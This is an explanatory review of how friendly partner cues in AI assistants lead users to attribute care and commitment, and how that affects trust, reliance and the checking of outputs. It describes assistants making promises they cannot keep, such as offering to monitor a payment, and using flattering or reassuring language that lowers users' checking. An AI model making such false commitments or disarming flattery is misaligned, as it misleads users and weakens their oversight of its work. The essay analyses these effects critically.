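# How users read care and partnership into AI assistants, and what this does to trust and oversight

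## Terms and measures: trust, reliance and oversight

The owner of a small firm is preparing a loan application with an AI assistant and mentions being nervous about the cash-flow table. The assistant replies, "We'll get this right together," and provides a revised table. The owner, who had been adding up every column by hand, now stops, although the reassurance gave no information about whether the arithmetic was correct. A wrong total that the owner would have caught could now go unnoticed.

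An assistant's friendliness can affect oversight through a sequence of steps. Its behavior gives the user the impression that it cares how things turn out, and this impression raises the user's trust. The user then accepts more of the output and checks it less closely. The sequence can break at any point, so evidence for one step is weak evidence for the next. For example, a user may enjoy the friendly wording without concluding that the assistant cares, or may believe that it means well and still check its arithmetic.

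A partner cue is a feature that suggests a shared effort, such as "we" language ("We'll get this right together"), expressed concern, visible effort or a promise to follow up. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, as a user does when reading feelings or intentions into a partner cue. Attribution of care is the narrower belief that the assistant is concerned for the user's interests or invested in the task. A user who finds a chatbot smug has anthropomorphised it without attributing any care to it.

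The first well-known case is ELIZA, a chatbot built in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum thought users unconsciously took the questions as signs of interest and emotional involvement, even when they knew the program had neither. If that is right, knowing how a program works does not by itself remove the impression. When the impression grows into a lasting bond, researchers call the bond a parasocial relationship, meaning a felt relationship with a media figure or persona that does not return it as a person would.

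### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Most research on automation takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using what the agent provides. Drawing on social psychology, they argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automated aid but lack the time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

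Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, so high trust is not a fault in itself. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. In their example of overtrust, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of distrust, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. The right level of trust can also differ between tasks. An assistant that writes well but adds badly warrants more trust in its prose than in its arithmetic, and a tone that is equally friendly in both does not help users tell which is more reliable.

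Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities. When an assistant seems to care, users can also have too much benevolence trust, the belief that the trusted party acts in their interest, even if they judge its ability accurately.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. The firm's owner makes an error of commission by copying a wrong total into the application, and an error of omission by failing to notice a tax payment that the assistant left out of the table. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that researchers often describe overreliance as errors of commission. A study that counts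 only accepted wrong answers will miss errors of omission.

Studies use "reliance" in different senses. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, follows a human-factors convention in which "compliance" means agreeing with an alarm, "reliance" means agreeing that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds, and "dependence" covers both. Most of the recent work on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly to mean acting on the AI's output, and the term has that meaning below.

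### Counting what people accept

Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and underreliance is the share of right outputs that a person rejects. Measuring either requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so a simple rate of agreement cannot replace them. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants used an automated aid that was right 87% of the time, and they agreed with it on 87% of trials. Although the two rates matched, participants agreed with the aid on 71% of the trials where it was wrong. They were not following it blindly, since they agreed with it less often on those trials than overall, but they missed most of its errors.

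Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance, meaning whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Thirteen reported overreliance, only eight reported underreliance, and sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions. The studies also differ in which cases they include in the denominator. Some count every wrong output, while others count only the wrong outputs shown to people whose first answer was right, on the grounds that the advice could do damage only in those cases.

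The choice of measure can completely change the result. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions, first alone and then with AI advice that the researchers had made wrong in five cases. Their published counts allow both calculations. Of the 1,115 judgments made with wrong advice, 625 (56%) ended wrong, but in 543 of those the doctor had been wrong before seeing the advice. Among the 569 cases in which the doctor began right, the wrong advice changed 82 (14%). The gap is wider for correct advice, where 30% of all final judgments were wrong, compared with 90% of those in which the doctor had begun wrong. A reader could therefore conclude from the same data that the doctors went along with more than half of the wrong advice or that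 they ignored nearly all advice.

Small numbers need the same caution. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, reported overreliance of 1.7% and underreliance of 3.9%. The overreliance figure covers only cases where the humans were right at first, so it is not comparable with the 71% above. Users of chat assistants often have no first answer, so the practical measure is the share of all wrong outputs that they accept. This measure overstates the assistant's influence, because some users would have made the same mistake alone. A comparison group working without the assistant can show how many.

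### Measuring the quality of checking

A person who reviews AI work is trying to detect errors, so the standard measures for detectors apply. Recall is the share of errors that the reviewer flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Oversight quality is broader than F1. A good reviewer finds errors, leaves correct work alone and passes a case to someone else when unsure.

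A measure of how well people check AI output should count false alarms as well as errors caught, because a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes this point using signal detection theory, which compares the rate of hits (errors caught) with the rate of false alarms (correct statements changed). Peh, Dodgson and colleagues are developing a commercial test of AI skills, and testing how well people check requires known errors. When they instructed the AI model to state a falsehood, it refused, and sometimes its explanation gave away the planted error. They now insert the errors by code after the model has replied.

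These measures can diverge, as this worked example shows. An assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases. A user who rejects an answer works the case out alone and gets it right half the time. User A accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. User B accepts all 80 right answers and 18 of the wrong ones.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance (right answers rejected) | 4 of 80, 5% | 0 of 80, 0% |
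| Overreliance (wrong answers accepted) | 15 of 20, 75% | 18 of 20, 90% |
| Recall (errors flagged) | 5 of 20, 25% | 2 of 20, 10% |
| Precision (flags that were errors) | 5 of 9, 56% | 2 of 2, 100% |
| F1 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Correct final answers | 80.5 | 81 |

User A scores 80.5, from the 76 right answers accepted plus half of the nine rejected cases (76 + 4.5). User B scores 81 (80 + 1). User B's overreliance is 90%, compared with 75% for User A, yet User B scores half a point higher. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would score 80. A study that reported only average accuracy would find almost no difference between reviewers who catch a quarter of the errors, a tenth of them, or none.

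Whether B is the worse reviewer depends on what happens to rejected cases. B never raises a false alarm, and it scores higher than A if users are right only half the time on their own. If users get rejected cases right with probability *x*, A scores 76 + 9*x* and B scores 80 + 2*x*, so A scores higher once *x* passes 4/7, or about 57%. If the workplace sends every rejected case to an expert who always gets it right, A scores 85 and B scores 82. In the original example, the errors A flags add little to its score only because nobody competent handles them.

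Peh and colleagues give a rule for how suspicious a reviewer should be. Before the reviewer treats an answer as wrong, the evidence of an error should outweigh the evidence against one by a factor equal to the odds that the answer is right, multiplied by the stakes of a false alarm relative to those of a miss. If the stakes are equal, the factor is 4 for an assistant that is right in 80 of 100 cases and 19 for one that is right in 95 of 100. People who check a better assistant less often may therefore be responding sensibly to its record. Checking less becomes overtrust when the reason is unrelated to the record, as it was for the firm's owner.

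Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a related objection to the usual definitions. They separate following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases. Their reanalysis of an experiment on law-school admission questions found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. On that evidence, a warning that made people generally more doubtful would have helped less than something that showed them which answers to check.

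### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than planting errors and counting how many they catch, and many researchers have used the first as a proxy for the second. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the experiments that measured both. The average correlation between trust and dependence across people was "quite low". When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's use of its output.

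Some studies find a much closer link. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment with 42 participants, found that trust and compliance correlated at 0.67 in one condition and 0.59 in the other, though even a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores and following AI advice correlated at 0.425. Among the dermatologists, by comparison, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance. The association is usually positive, but its size varies widely between tasks.

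Küper and colleagues found that more trusting dermatologists were more likely to follow both correct and incorrect advice. A high trust score therefore cannot be used to tell which of the two a person is doing, and a stronger correlation would not change that.

Trust and behaviour can also diverge. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants relied on the system more when its reliability rose and less when it fell, but their reported trust did not change. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI systems as shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, but still relied on them heavily. A researcher using only a questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the first group was insensitive to the system's performance and that the second was cautious.

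According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on a three-item trust scale change when experimenters vary how trustworthy a system is, and they predict people's intention to rely on it. The scale is therefore suitable for studying the step from perceived care to trust, but it gives at most a hint about the later steps. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people with higher trust scores made less use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation was modest (−0.29) and doesn't show whether the trust or the lower use of evidence came first.

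Conversation also makes the behavioural measures harder to apply. The worked example assumes 100 separate answers, each right or wrong and each accepted or rejected. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that users rarely make such clear-cut decisions in a chat. A user may keep one paragraph of a reply, drop another, and adopt the framing of the whole without noticing. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no agreed right answer to score against. They propose controlled studies with planted errors that also track whether people check the answers, for instance by clicking on sources. Chat logs from ordinary use are more realistic but less complete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they record what users type next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions. In the loan application example, the log would show a friendly sentence and a thank-you,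 but not that the owner had stopped adding up the columns.

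## What makes an assistant seem to care

An assistant helping a business owner with a loan application might write, "We'll get this right together." The owner probably knows that a language model can easily produce that sentence, but may still feel that someone else is working on the application. Psychologists explain this feeling in several ways, and they disagree about whether the owner has to believe anything about the assistant to have it.

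### Why people respond socially to machines

The best-known explanation is "computers are social actors", or CASA, which Clifford Nass and colleagues developed in the early 1990s. They argued that people automatically apply human social rules to computers, even when they know that a computer has no feelings. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) summarises the evolutionary argument that people never evolved a separate way of reacting to machines that behave socially, because for almost all of human history only living creatures did so. Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves distinguished this reaction from anthropomorphism, which they regarded as a conscious belief that takes effort to sustain.

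Their classic 1994 experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually give kinder answers when someone asks about their own performance than when a third party asks. In the study, students took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer on the same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the identical one. The result was striking because the program did so little to encourage politeness. It called itself "this computer", never "I", and expressed no emotion.

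Heyselaar ran the first direct replication, with 132 participants, and found no effect. Both groups gave an average of 5.7. The study could have missed a small effect, but the sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized one with reasonable confidence, and nothing close to the original difference appeared. Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to technology while it is new, and that desktop computers stopped being new long ago. Another possible explanation is that participants used to cloud services may have assumed the two machines shared their data, and so were polite on both. This fits with both groups scoring about as high as the "polite" group of 1994, although a comparison across three decades and two countries is weak evidence.

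If the novelty explanation is right, social responses to chatbots should fade as chatbots become ordinary. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects, but does not show, that CASA will hold for chatbots in the near future, because they are still new and give off much richer social cues than a desktop computer. The failed replication used a program that avoided the word "I", so it is a poor guide to assistants that use the word constantly. It is stronger evidence against the claim that the response is automatic, universal and permanent.

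CASA also leaves a gap where care is concerned. An owner who types "thank you" out of habit has followed a social rule without believing that the assistant is concerned about the loan. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, try to explain when people do form such beliefs. Their theory has three factors:

- Elicited agent knowledge is what people already know about humans and apply to something else when it resembles one. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, lists voice, gesture and apparent membership of the user's own group among the features that bring this knowledge to mind.
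- Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what the other party will do. When a system is hard to predict, explaining it by its intentions is a convenient way to make sense of it.
- Sociality motivation is the wish for company, which is stronger in people who lack it.

According to the theory, the same sentence will affect users differently. All three factors are present when an owner works alone late at night with a program whose answers are hard to predict, but there may be none when a bored accountant uses the same program through a spreadsheet.

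In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had more than two thousand people compare characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on 18 mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions. Experience covers feelings such as hunger, pain and joy. Agency covers thinking and acting, including planning, memory, self-control and recognising what others feel. Respondents gave the robot some agency and almost no experience. Care seems to need both. Noticing that a user is nervous about a loan application takes agency, but minding whether the loan comes through takes experience. A user could believe that an assistant notices the nervousness without believing that it minds about the outcome, and a questionnaire item about "empathy" would not separate the two.

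### The cues, one by one

The most obvious partner cue is expressed concern, such as "That sounds stressful. Are you managing to get any rest before the deadline?" Here the assistant shows that it has recognised an emotion, and it asks about the user instead of the table. Strictly, this demonstrates only agency, and the user supplies any impression that the assistant cares about the answer.

"We" language, as in "We still need to sort out March", puts the user and the assistant in one group. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on conversational agents, reports that in early CASA experiments, people who shared a team colour with a computer thought more highly of it and cooperated more with it than people on a different team. *Talking body* cites a similar early finding for the label "teammate". In both cases the experimenters declared the partnership at the start, so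 neither finding shows what an occasional "we" does in the middle of a chat.

Memory of the user differs in that it can be useful in its own right, as when an assistant says, "You mentioned that your largest client pays late, so I've moved that income to May." In a person, remembering such a detail is evidence of having listened. People reward partners who adapt to them. In *The fruits of our labour*, participants pressed a key about 246 times on average to help a drumming partner who had matched their timing, and about 210 times for one who had not. The gap was wider when participants thought the partner who had not adapted could have done so, which suggests that they were rewarding apparent willingness as well as the adaptation itself. Users may also see willingness in an assistant that has stored a detail about a client, and favour it for that.

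An assistant makes its effort visible when it writes, "I've gone through all twelve months twice and found a mismatch in August." A progress message or a long display of reasoning can give the same impression. Visible effort is the cue that has been tested most carefully, although the experiments used a video game rather than an assistant.

An assistant can also seem to care when it apologizes, as in "I'm sorry, I put the tax payment in the wrong month. I've fixed it." *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment* (Székely, Powell and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which people were more patient with a faulty robot if it reacted with negative emotion and tried to correct its mistake. Because the robot did both, the finding does not show how much expressing regret alone would have affected people's patience.

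An assistant might promise to follow up by saying, "I'll check the totals again before you submit on Friday." Of all these cues, a promise is the most plainly connected to oversight, because it gives the owner a specific reason to skip a check that now seems to be someone else's job. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, argue that a sense of commitment makes people more willing to rely on what others will contribute. Roboticists have built promises into machines before. Székely and colleagues describe Rackham, a museum guide robot that made explicit agreements with visitors to show them round. It acted on these agreements by monitoring whether visitors were following, waiting for them and adjusting its pace to theirs.

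Praise ("You've kept really careful records") makes people like a computer more, as *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* also reports. In an experiment E.-J. Lee published in 2010, participants were more attracted to a computer that flattered them, but also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. Someone reading praise while filling out a loan application may therefore be less guarded than a participant with nothing else to think about.

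### What users notice

The catalogue above is a researcher's list, but Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked users for their own in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. In the first of two studies, 1,100 people in ten countries talked for about four minutes, in their own language, with a chatbot running a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers told participants that they were talking to a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human or claim human characteristics. Participants then rated the chatbot on five-point scales and described in their own words what had made them feel that they were, or were not, talking to a human.

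Three of the researchers drew up a list of themes from a sample of the written answers and added ten attributes from existing scales. They then had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, look for each theme in all 1,100 answers. Conversation flow came up in 32.1% of them, understanding of the user's perspective in 24.4%, response speed in 22.5% and authenticity in 18.4%. Intelligence appeared in 8.8% and empathy in 5.5%. Consciousness and warmth each appeared in fewer than 0.5%.

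The ratings differ sharply from the written answers. 90% of participants rated the chatbot as at least somewhat intelligent, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious. Part of the gap may come from the scales, which introduce words that participants might never have thought of. Someone asked to rate how "conscious" a chatbot is may take the word to mean "responsive". Alternatively, the ratings may reflect what participants really concluded, and the written answers may give their reasons. A person could decide that the chatbot was conscious because the conversation flowed, and then mention only the flow.

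In the researchers' second study, when they made a chatbot's design and conversation more humanlike, users rated it as more humanlike but not as more conscious. This counts slightly against the idea that users infer consciousness from the way a chatbot talks. The 75% is therefore poor evidence that three in four users hold a settled belief about machine consciousness. Users rarely used the word in the written answers, but nobody had asked them about it, so this is equally poor evidence that they reject the idea.

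The written answers need careful interpretation too, because the researchers counted every mention of a theme, whether it made the assistant seem more human or less. A participant who wrote that instant replies revealed a machine therefore counts towards the 22.5% for speed. The question was also about seeming human, which is broader than seeming to care. The theme closest to care is understanding of the user's perspective, which belongs to agency in Gray and colleagues' terms. Participants mentioned being understood much more often than they mentioned warmth.

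Humanlikeness ratings also varied among users, averaging 3.98 out of 5 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings rose with age to a peak in the late forties (calculated from the published coefficients) and then fell. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did heavy and light users of AI. If social responses depended mainly on novelty, as Heyselaar suggests for desktop computers, heavy users should have found the chatbot less humanlike. The lack of a significant difference is only suggestive evidence against that explanation, because people who find chatbots humanlike may also choose to use them more.

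### Separating warmth, competence and empathy

People's written accounts of a conversation may not identify what influenced them. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied the chatbot's behaviour directly. Their 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, each had 18 interactions with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 participants, the researchers' instructions to the model varied its warmth (friendliness) and its competence (capability and coherence). For the other 57, the instructions varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone else is feeling) and its affective empathy (sharing the feeling). In a reply to the nervous owner, "You seem worried that the bank will question the March figures" is closer to cognitive empathy, and "I feel anxious about this too" is closer to affective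 empathy.

Each quality had a minimal, a medium and a maximal level, and each participant experienced all nine combinations of the two qualities in their condition. After every two interactions, they rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The table shows the change in rating when a quality went from minimal to maximal.

| Quality increased | Perceived human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
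| Competence | no significant effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant effect |

Warmth had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, and competence had the largest effect on how much people trusted it. The size of each effect depends on how bad the minimal version was, and a chatbot told to be incompetent may be much further from normal than one told to be curt. The results therefore don't show that competence is four times as important to trust as warmth.

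Users trusted the chatbot more when it showed that it understood their state of mind, but not when it appeared to share their feelings, although both sorts of empathy made it seem more human. This agrees with the written answers in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study, where participants often mentioned having their perspective understood but seldom mentioned empathy by name. An assistant may therefore gain little trust by claiming emotions of its own.

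Most of the effect of warmth on trust came from the step from minimal to medium warmth, which raised trust by 0.54. Going from medium to maximal added nothing significant. Kadambi and colleagues found no interaction between warmth and competence, so they had no sign that users discounted warmth when the chatbot was plainly incompetent, though a study of 58 people is weak evidence that no interaction exists. Warmth also raised ratings of how useful the chatbot was by about half a point. In separate analyses, some of the effects were stronger for personal topics such as relationship advice, but in the main analysis the topic explained little and no difference between topics remained significant after statistical correction.

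An experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao came closer than any of these ratings to measuring whether people attribute care to an assistant. The researchers asked about "perceived moral emotion", the belief that a system can feel or express concern, sympathy and care. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how 447 people in China talked to a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was either warm, with expressions of care and emojis, or formal and efficient. It then gave a scripted opinion on a moral dilemma.

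Whether warmth led people to attribute more moral emotion to the chatbot depended on the stakes. When the dilemma involved harm but no risk of death, participants tended to see the warm chatbot as more capable of moral emotion and more trustworthy. In life-and-death cases, they attributed more emotion to the formal one, particularly when it accepted a lesser harm to prevent a greater one. Participants apparently judged the chatbot's concern by what it recommended and by whether its tone suited the situation. A cheerful "We'll get this right together" might therefore seem caring to someone tidying up a table but careless to someone about to lose their firm.

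### Effort and the sense of commitment

Partner cues may also change what users feel they owe in return. John Michael and colleagues have studied this as the "sense of commitment", which *The Compass of Commitment* describes as a disposition to persist in a joint action despite distractions and temptations. They hypothesize that people feel more committed when a partner has visibly put in effort, because the effort suggests that the partner values the task and would be disappointed to see them stop.

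*Investing in Commitment* (Székely and Michael, 2018) reports an experiment with a two-player version of the video game Snake. The participant steered the snake left and right, and a partner steered it up and down, to collect apples. Before each round, the participant watched the partner solve a captcha, a puzzle that requires reading distorted text. The captcha had either 3 characters and took 4 seconds, or 12 characters and took 16 seconds. During the round, the apples appeared more and more slowly, and the participant pressed a key when it seemed time to give up.

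The 26 participants played with a program, but believed they were playing with a person they had met in the waiting area, who was now in the next room. They persisted about 9% longer after a hard captcha than after an easy one, an average of 85.5 seconds compared with 78.3.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 26 people and told them the truth about the program. The difference almost vanished, at 99.1 seconds against 98.1. This also answered the objection that participants had persisted longer only because they had waited longer for the round to begin. In a third experiment, participants solved the captchas themselves, and the hard ones did not make them persist longer. That counts against the idea that people were only trying to make their earlier effort worthwhile.

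Székely and colleagues later told 26 people that they were playing over the internet with iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa, and showed them videos of the robot practising. The partner was again a program. Participants persisted for 83.5 seconds after a hard captcha and 74.0 after an easy one. With the same sort of program as a partner, people persisted longer after a hard captcha when they believed it was a person or a humanoid robot, but not when they knew it was an algorithm. The samples were small and the researchers analysed each experiment separately, so the contrast between the robot and the algorithm is less certain than either result alone.

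Other experiments give the general idea some support. *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity are boosted by perception of a partner's effort* reports that people worked harder, and earned more points, when their partner seemed to have worked hard. In *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment* (Vignolo, Powell and colleagues, 2022), people taught movements to an iCub robot that either adapted to their demonstrations or did not. They put more effort into teaching the adaptive robot only if they had met the unadaptive version first. People may need something to compare a display of effort with before they respond to it.

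None of these experiments used a chat assistant, and it is hard to say which of the partners an assistant most resembles. Users generally know that an assistant is software, so if they respond as players did to the algorithm, a message about its hard work should not move them. But the algorithm in the game had no name and never spoke. Székely and colleagues suggest that being able to communicate with a robot would strengthen people's commitment to it, and they leave open whether machines without a human shape can produce the effect. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* notes that telling users they are dealing with an AI leaves the social cues in place but may change how users interpret them.

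If visible effort does make people feel committed to an assistant, that feeling could either strengthen or weaken oversight. Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, want designers to encourage it, partly because it could keep people vigilant when a robot works so smoothly that watching it becomes dull. Michael and Salice expect it to make people more willing to rely on their partners. The owner who reads that the assistant has gone through all twelve months twice might feel obliged to go through them once more, or might decide that twice was enough. Persistence in the snake game doesn't show which is more likely, because the players had none of their partner's work to check.

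## When the impression of commitment is mistaken

While working on the loan application, the owner mentions that the firm's largest client is late with an invoice. The assistant replies, "I'll keep an eye on that payment and let you know if it becomes a problem." The owner closes the browser and goes home. The reply could have left the owner with any of three beliefs:

- Concern: the assistant minds whether the money arrives.
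- Disposition: the assistant will reliably check for the payment and send a warning.
- Obligation: the assistant has taken on a duty, and the owner can hold it to that duty.

If a conscientious bookkeeper had made the promise, all of these would normally be true. With software, any of them can be true while the others are false. The product might check the firm's bank feed every morning and send an alert if the invoice is unpaid, while the terms of service disclaim any duty to do so. The owner is then right about the disposition and wrong about the obligation, and the alert will arrive whether or not the software feels any concern. Or the owner may have paid for monitoring under a contract, but a fault has stopped the daily check. The company, not the assistant, then has an obligation, but no warning will come. The model might even have felt something like concern as it produced the reply,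 but if the program does nothing until the owner next types a message, nobody is monitoring the payment.

An ordinary chat window may have neither the scheduled task nor the contract, in which case the promise is false. The owner can test for a disposition by checking whether alerts arrive when clients pay late, and for an obligation by reading the contract, but there is no accepted test for concern.

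The promise is convincing partly because the model learned its wording from people. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes humanlike cues that designers add on purpose, such as a name or a typing icon, from cues that a model picks up from human-written training text. People who write "I'll keep an eye on it" can usually do so and expect a complaint if they forget, so their words are decent evidence of a commitment. A model can learn the same words even if the program around it has no way to keep watch.

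### Good will, promises and walking together

*Trust and Antitrust* (Annette Baier, 1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance by defining trust as reliance on another's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they had never depended on his good will. Baier also describes trusting as entrusting, in which one person gives another some control over a thing they value and some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has failed as a babysitter, however well he meant.

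Baier's account fits the belief that the assistant is concerned for its user. If the assistant has no good will, an owner who counts on the alert is in the position of Kant's neighbours. The comparison with a clock is awkward, though, because a clock has no discretion and an assistant may have a good deal. If the assistant responded to the late invoice by sending the client a threatening letter, it would have overstepped much as the babysitter did, whether or not it had good will. Karen Jones, who also ties trust to good will, wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). She meant to include firms and government bodies, so the phrase does not settle whether a language model qualifies.

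Katherine Hawley (2014) thought that commitment, rather than good will, distinguishes trust from mere reliance. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Her example is a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague, but you would have no grounds for feeling betrayed if one day there were no food. You might have grounds if the two of you had talked about tomorrow's lunch and you had said how much you were looking forward to it.

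This suits the owner's case better, since the assistant used the words of a promise. For Hawley, to distrust someone is to believe they have a commitment but decline to rely on them to meet it. An owner who thinks software cannot make commitments therefore neither trusts nor distrusts the assistant. Advice to "distrust AI" would make no sense to that owner, though advice to rely on it less would. Hawley's account also moves attention away from motives. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019), which draws on her work, argues that trust in officials is mainly a judgment about which commitments they have and whether they are fulfilling them. The owner could judge the company that sells the assistant in the same way, without any view on what the assistant feels.

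"We'll get this right together" suggests a joint commitment, which is more than a promise from one side. Margaret Gilbert's work on joint commitment starts from two people taking a walk together. As Michael and Salice describe the example, each walker is likely to feel obliged to keep to a pace the other can manage, to wait while the other ties a shoe, and not to veer off into the woods without explanation. Each also feels entitled to reprimand the other for failing to do these things. The example fits a user and an assistant badly. The user can close the window in the middle of a reply and owes nobody an explanation. Reprimanding the assistant doesn't work as a sanction either. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Code That Binds Us* that assistants are invulnerable to the ordinary sanctions of a relationship, such as disappointment, anger or a loss of respect. A user who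 complains will probably get a gracious apology, but the assistant loses nothing by giving it.

### How a one-sided sense of commitment grows

The owner can feel that a commitment exists when none does, because the feeling requires much less than a commitment. In *The Sense of Commitment*, Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016) separate the two. A commitment in the strict sense needs an assurance that one party gives and the other acknowledges, so it either exists or it doesn't, whereas the feeling comes in degrees. When one person wants an outcome and another's contribution is crucial to it, the first senses a commitment to the extent that they expect the contribution *because* they want the outcome and need the help. For example, if Carla runs for a lift as the doors close and Victor is standing next to the button, she may feel that he is committed to pressing it, although he has promised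 nothing and may not feel committed himself.

Repetition, effort (as in the video-game experiments) and reliance all strengthen the feeling of commitment. Michael and colleagues adapt another of Gilbert's examples, in which two factory workers, Polly and Pam, smoke together every afternoon without ever having agreed to. If Pam has stopped bringing a lighter because Polly always has one, both are likely to think that Polly owes an explanation when she doesn't show up. *Turning on the we-mode*, a review of research on joint action, adds close coordination to the list. In one set of experiments, observers thought that people were more likely to resist outside temptations when their tasks depended on each other. A long chat in which every message builds on the last may give a similar impression.

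This account describes the owner well, and it points to a danger in relying on an assistant. Between two people, reliance partly justifies itself, because when Polly notices that Pam depends on her for a lighter, she has a reason to turn up. When the owner stops keeping a separate list of unpaid invoices, the owner may likewise come to see the assistant as more committed and expect more from it, even though it is no more likely to send an alert than before.

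Michael and colleagues treat whether the owner's expectation is correct as a question separate from the account. Michael and Salice discuss the objection that robots cannot commit because they only do what they are programmed to do. They leave open whether robots can commit, but observe that people act on the feeling of commitment anyway. A man may get angry with his phone, for example, as though it had betrayed him, when it fails to produce the address of a party. They also suggest building robots that register what people expect of them and act on it. The impression of commitment would then have some basis in the robot's behaviour, whatever one thinks of its inner life.

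### Is the attribution always an error?

Some philosophers think that users who trust an AI assistant misunderstand what kind of thing it is. *Keep Trusting* reports that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis call the usual talk of trust in voice assistants "fundamentally misplaced". They argue that trusting someone involves judging their inner states, values and commitments, and that AI systems have none of these, so people can rely on them but cannot properly trust them.

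Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, collect several replies. One is that people can trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting those who built and tested it. This seems right, and it helps especially with obligation, because it identifies people who can have obligations. Another reply is that people who know they are dealing with a machine still experience the relationship as one of trust. This shows that they have the attitude, but not that it is warranted. The researchers also argue that AI systems are too unpredictable for "reliance" to describe the relationship, and that uncertainty is part of what makes trust necessary. This reply is the weakest, because the weather is uncertain too, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it as an example of something people rely on without trusting.

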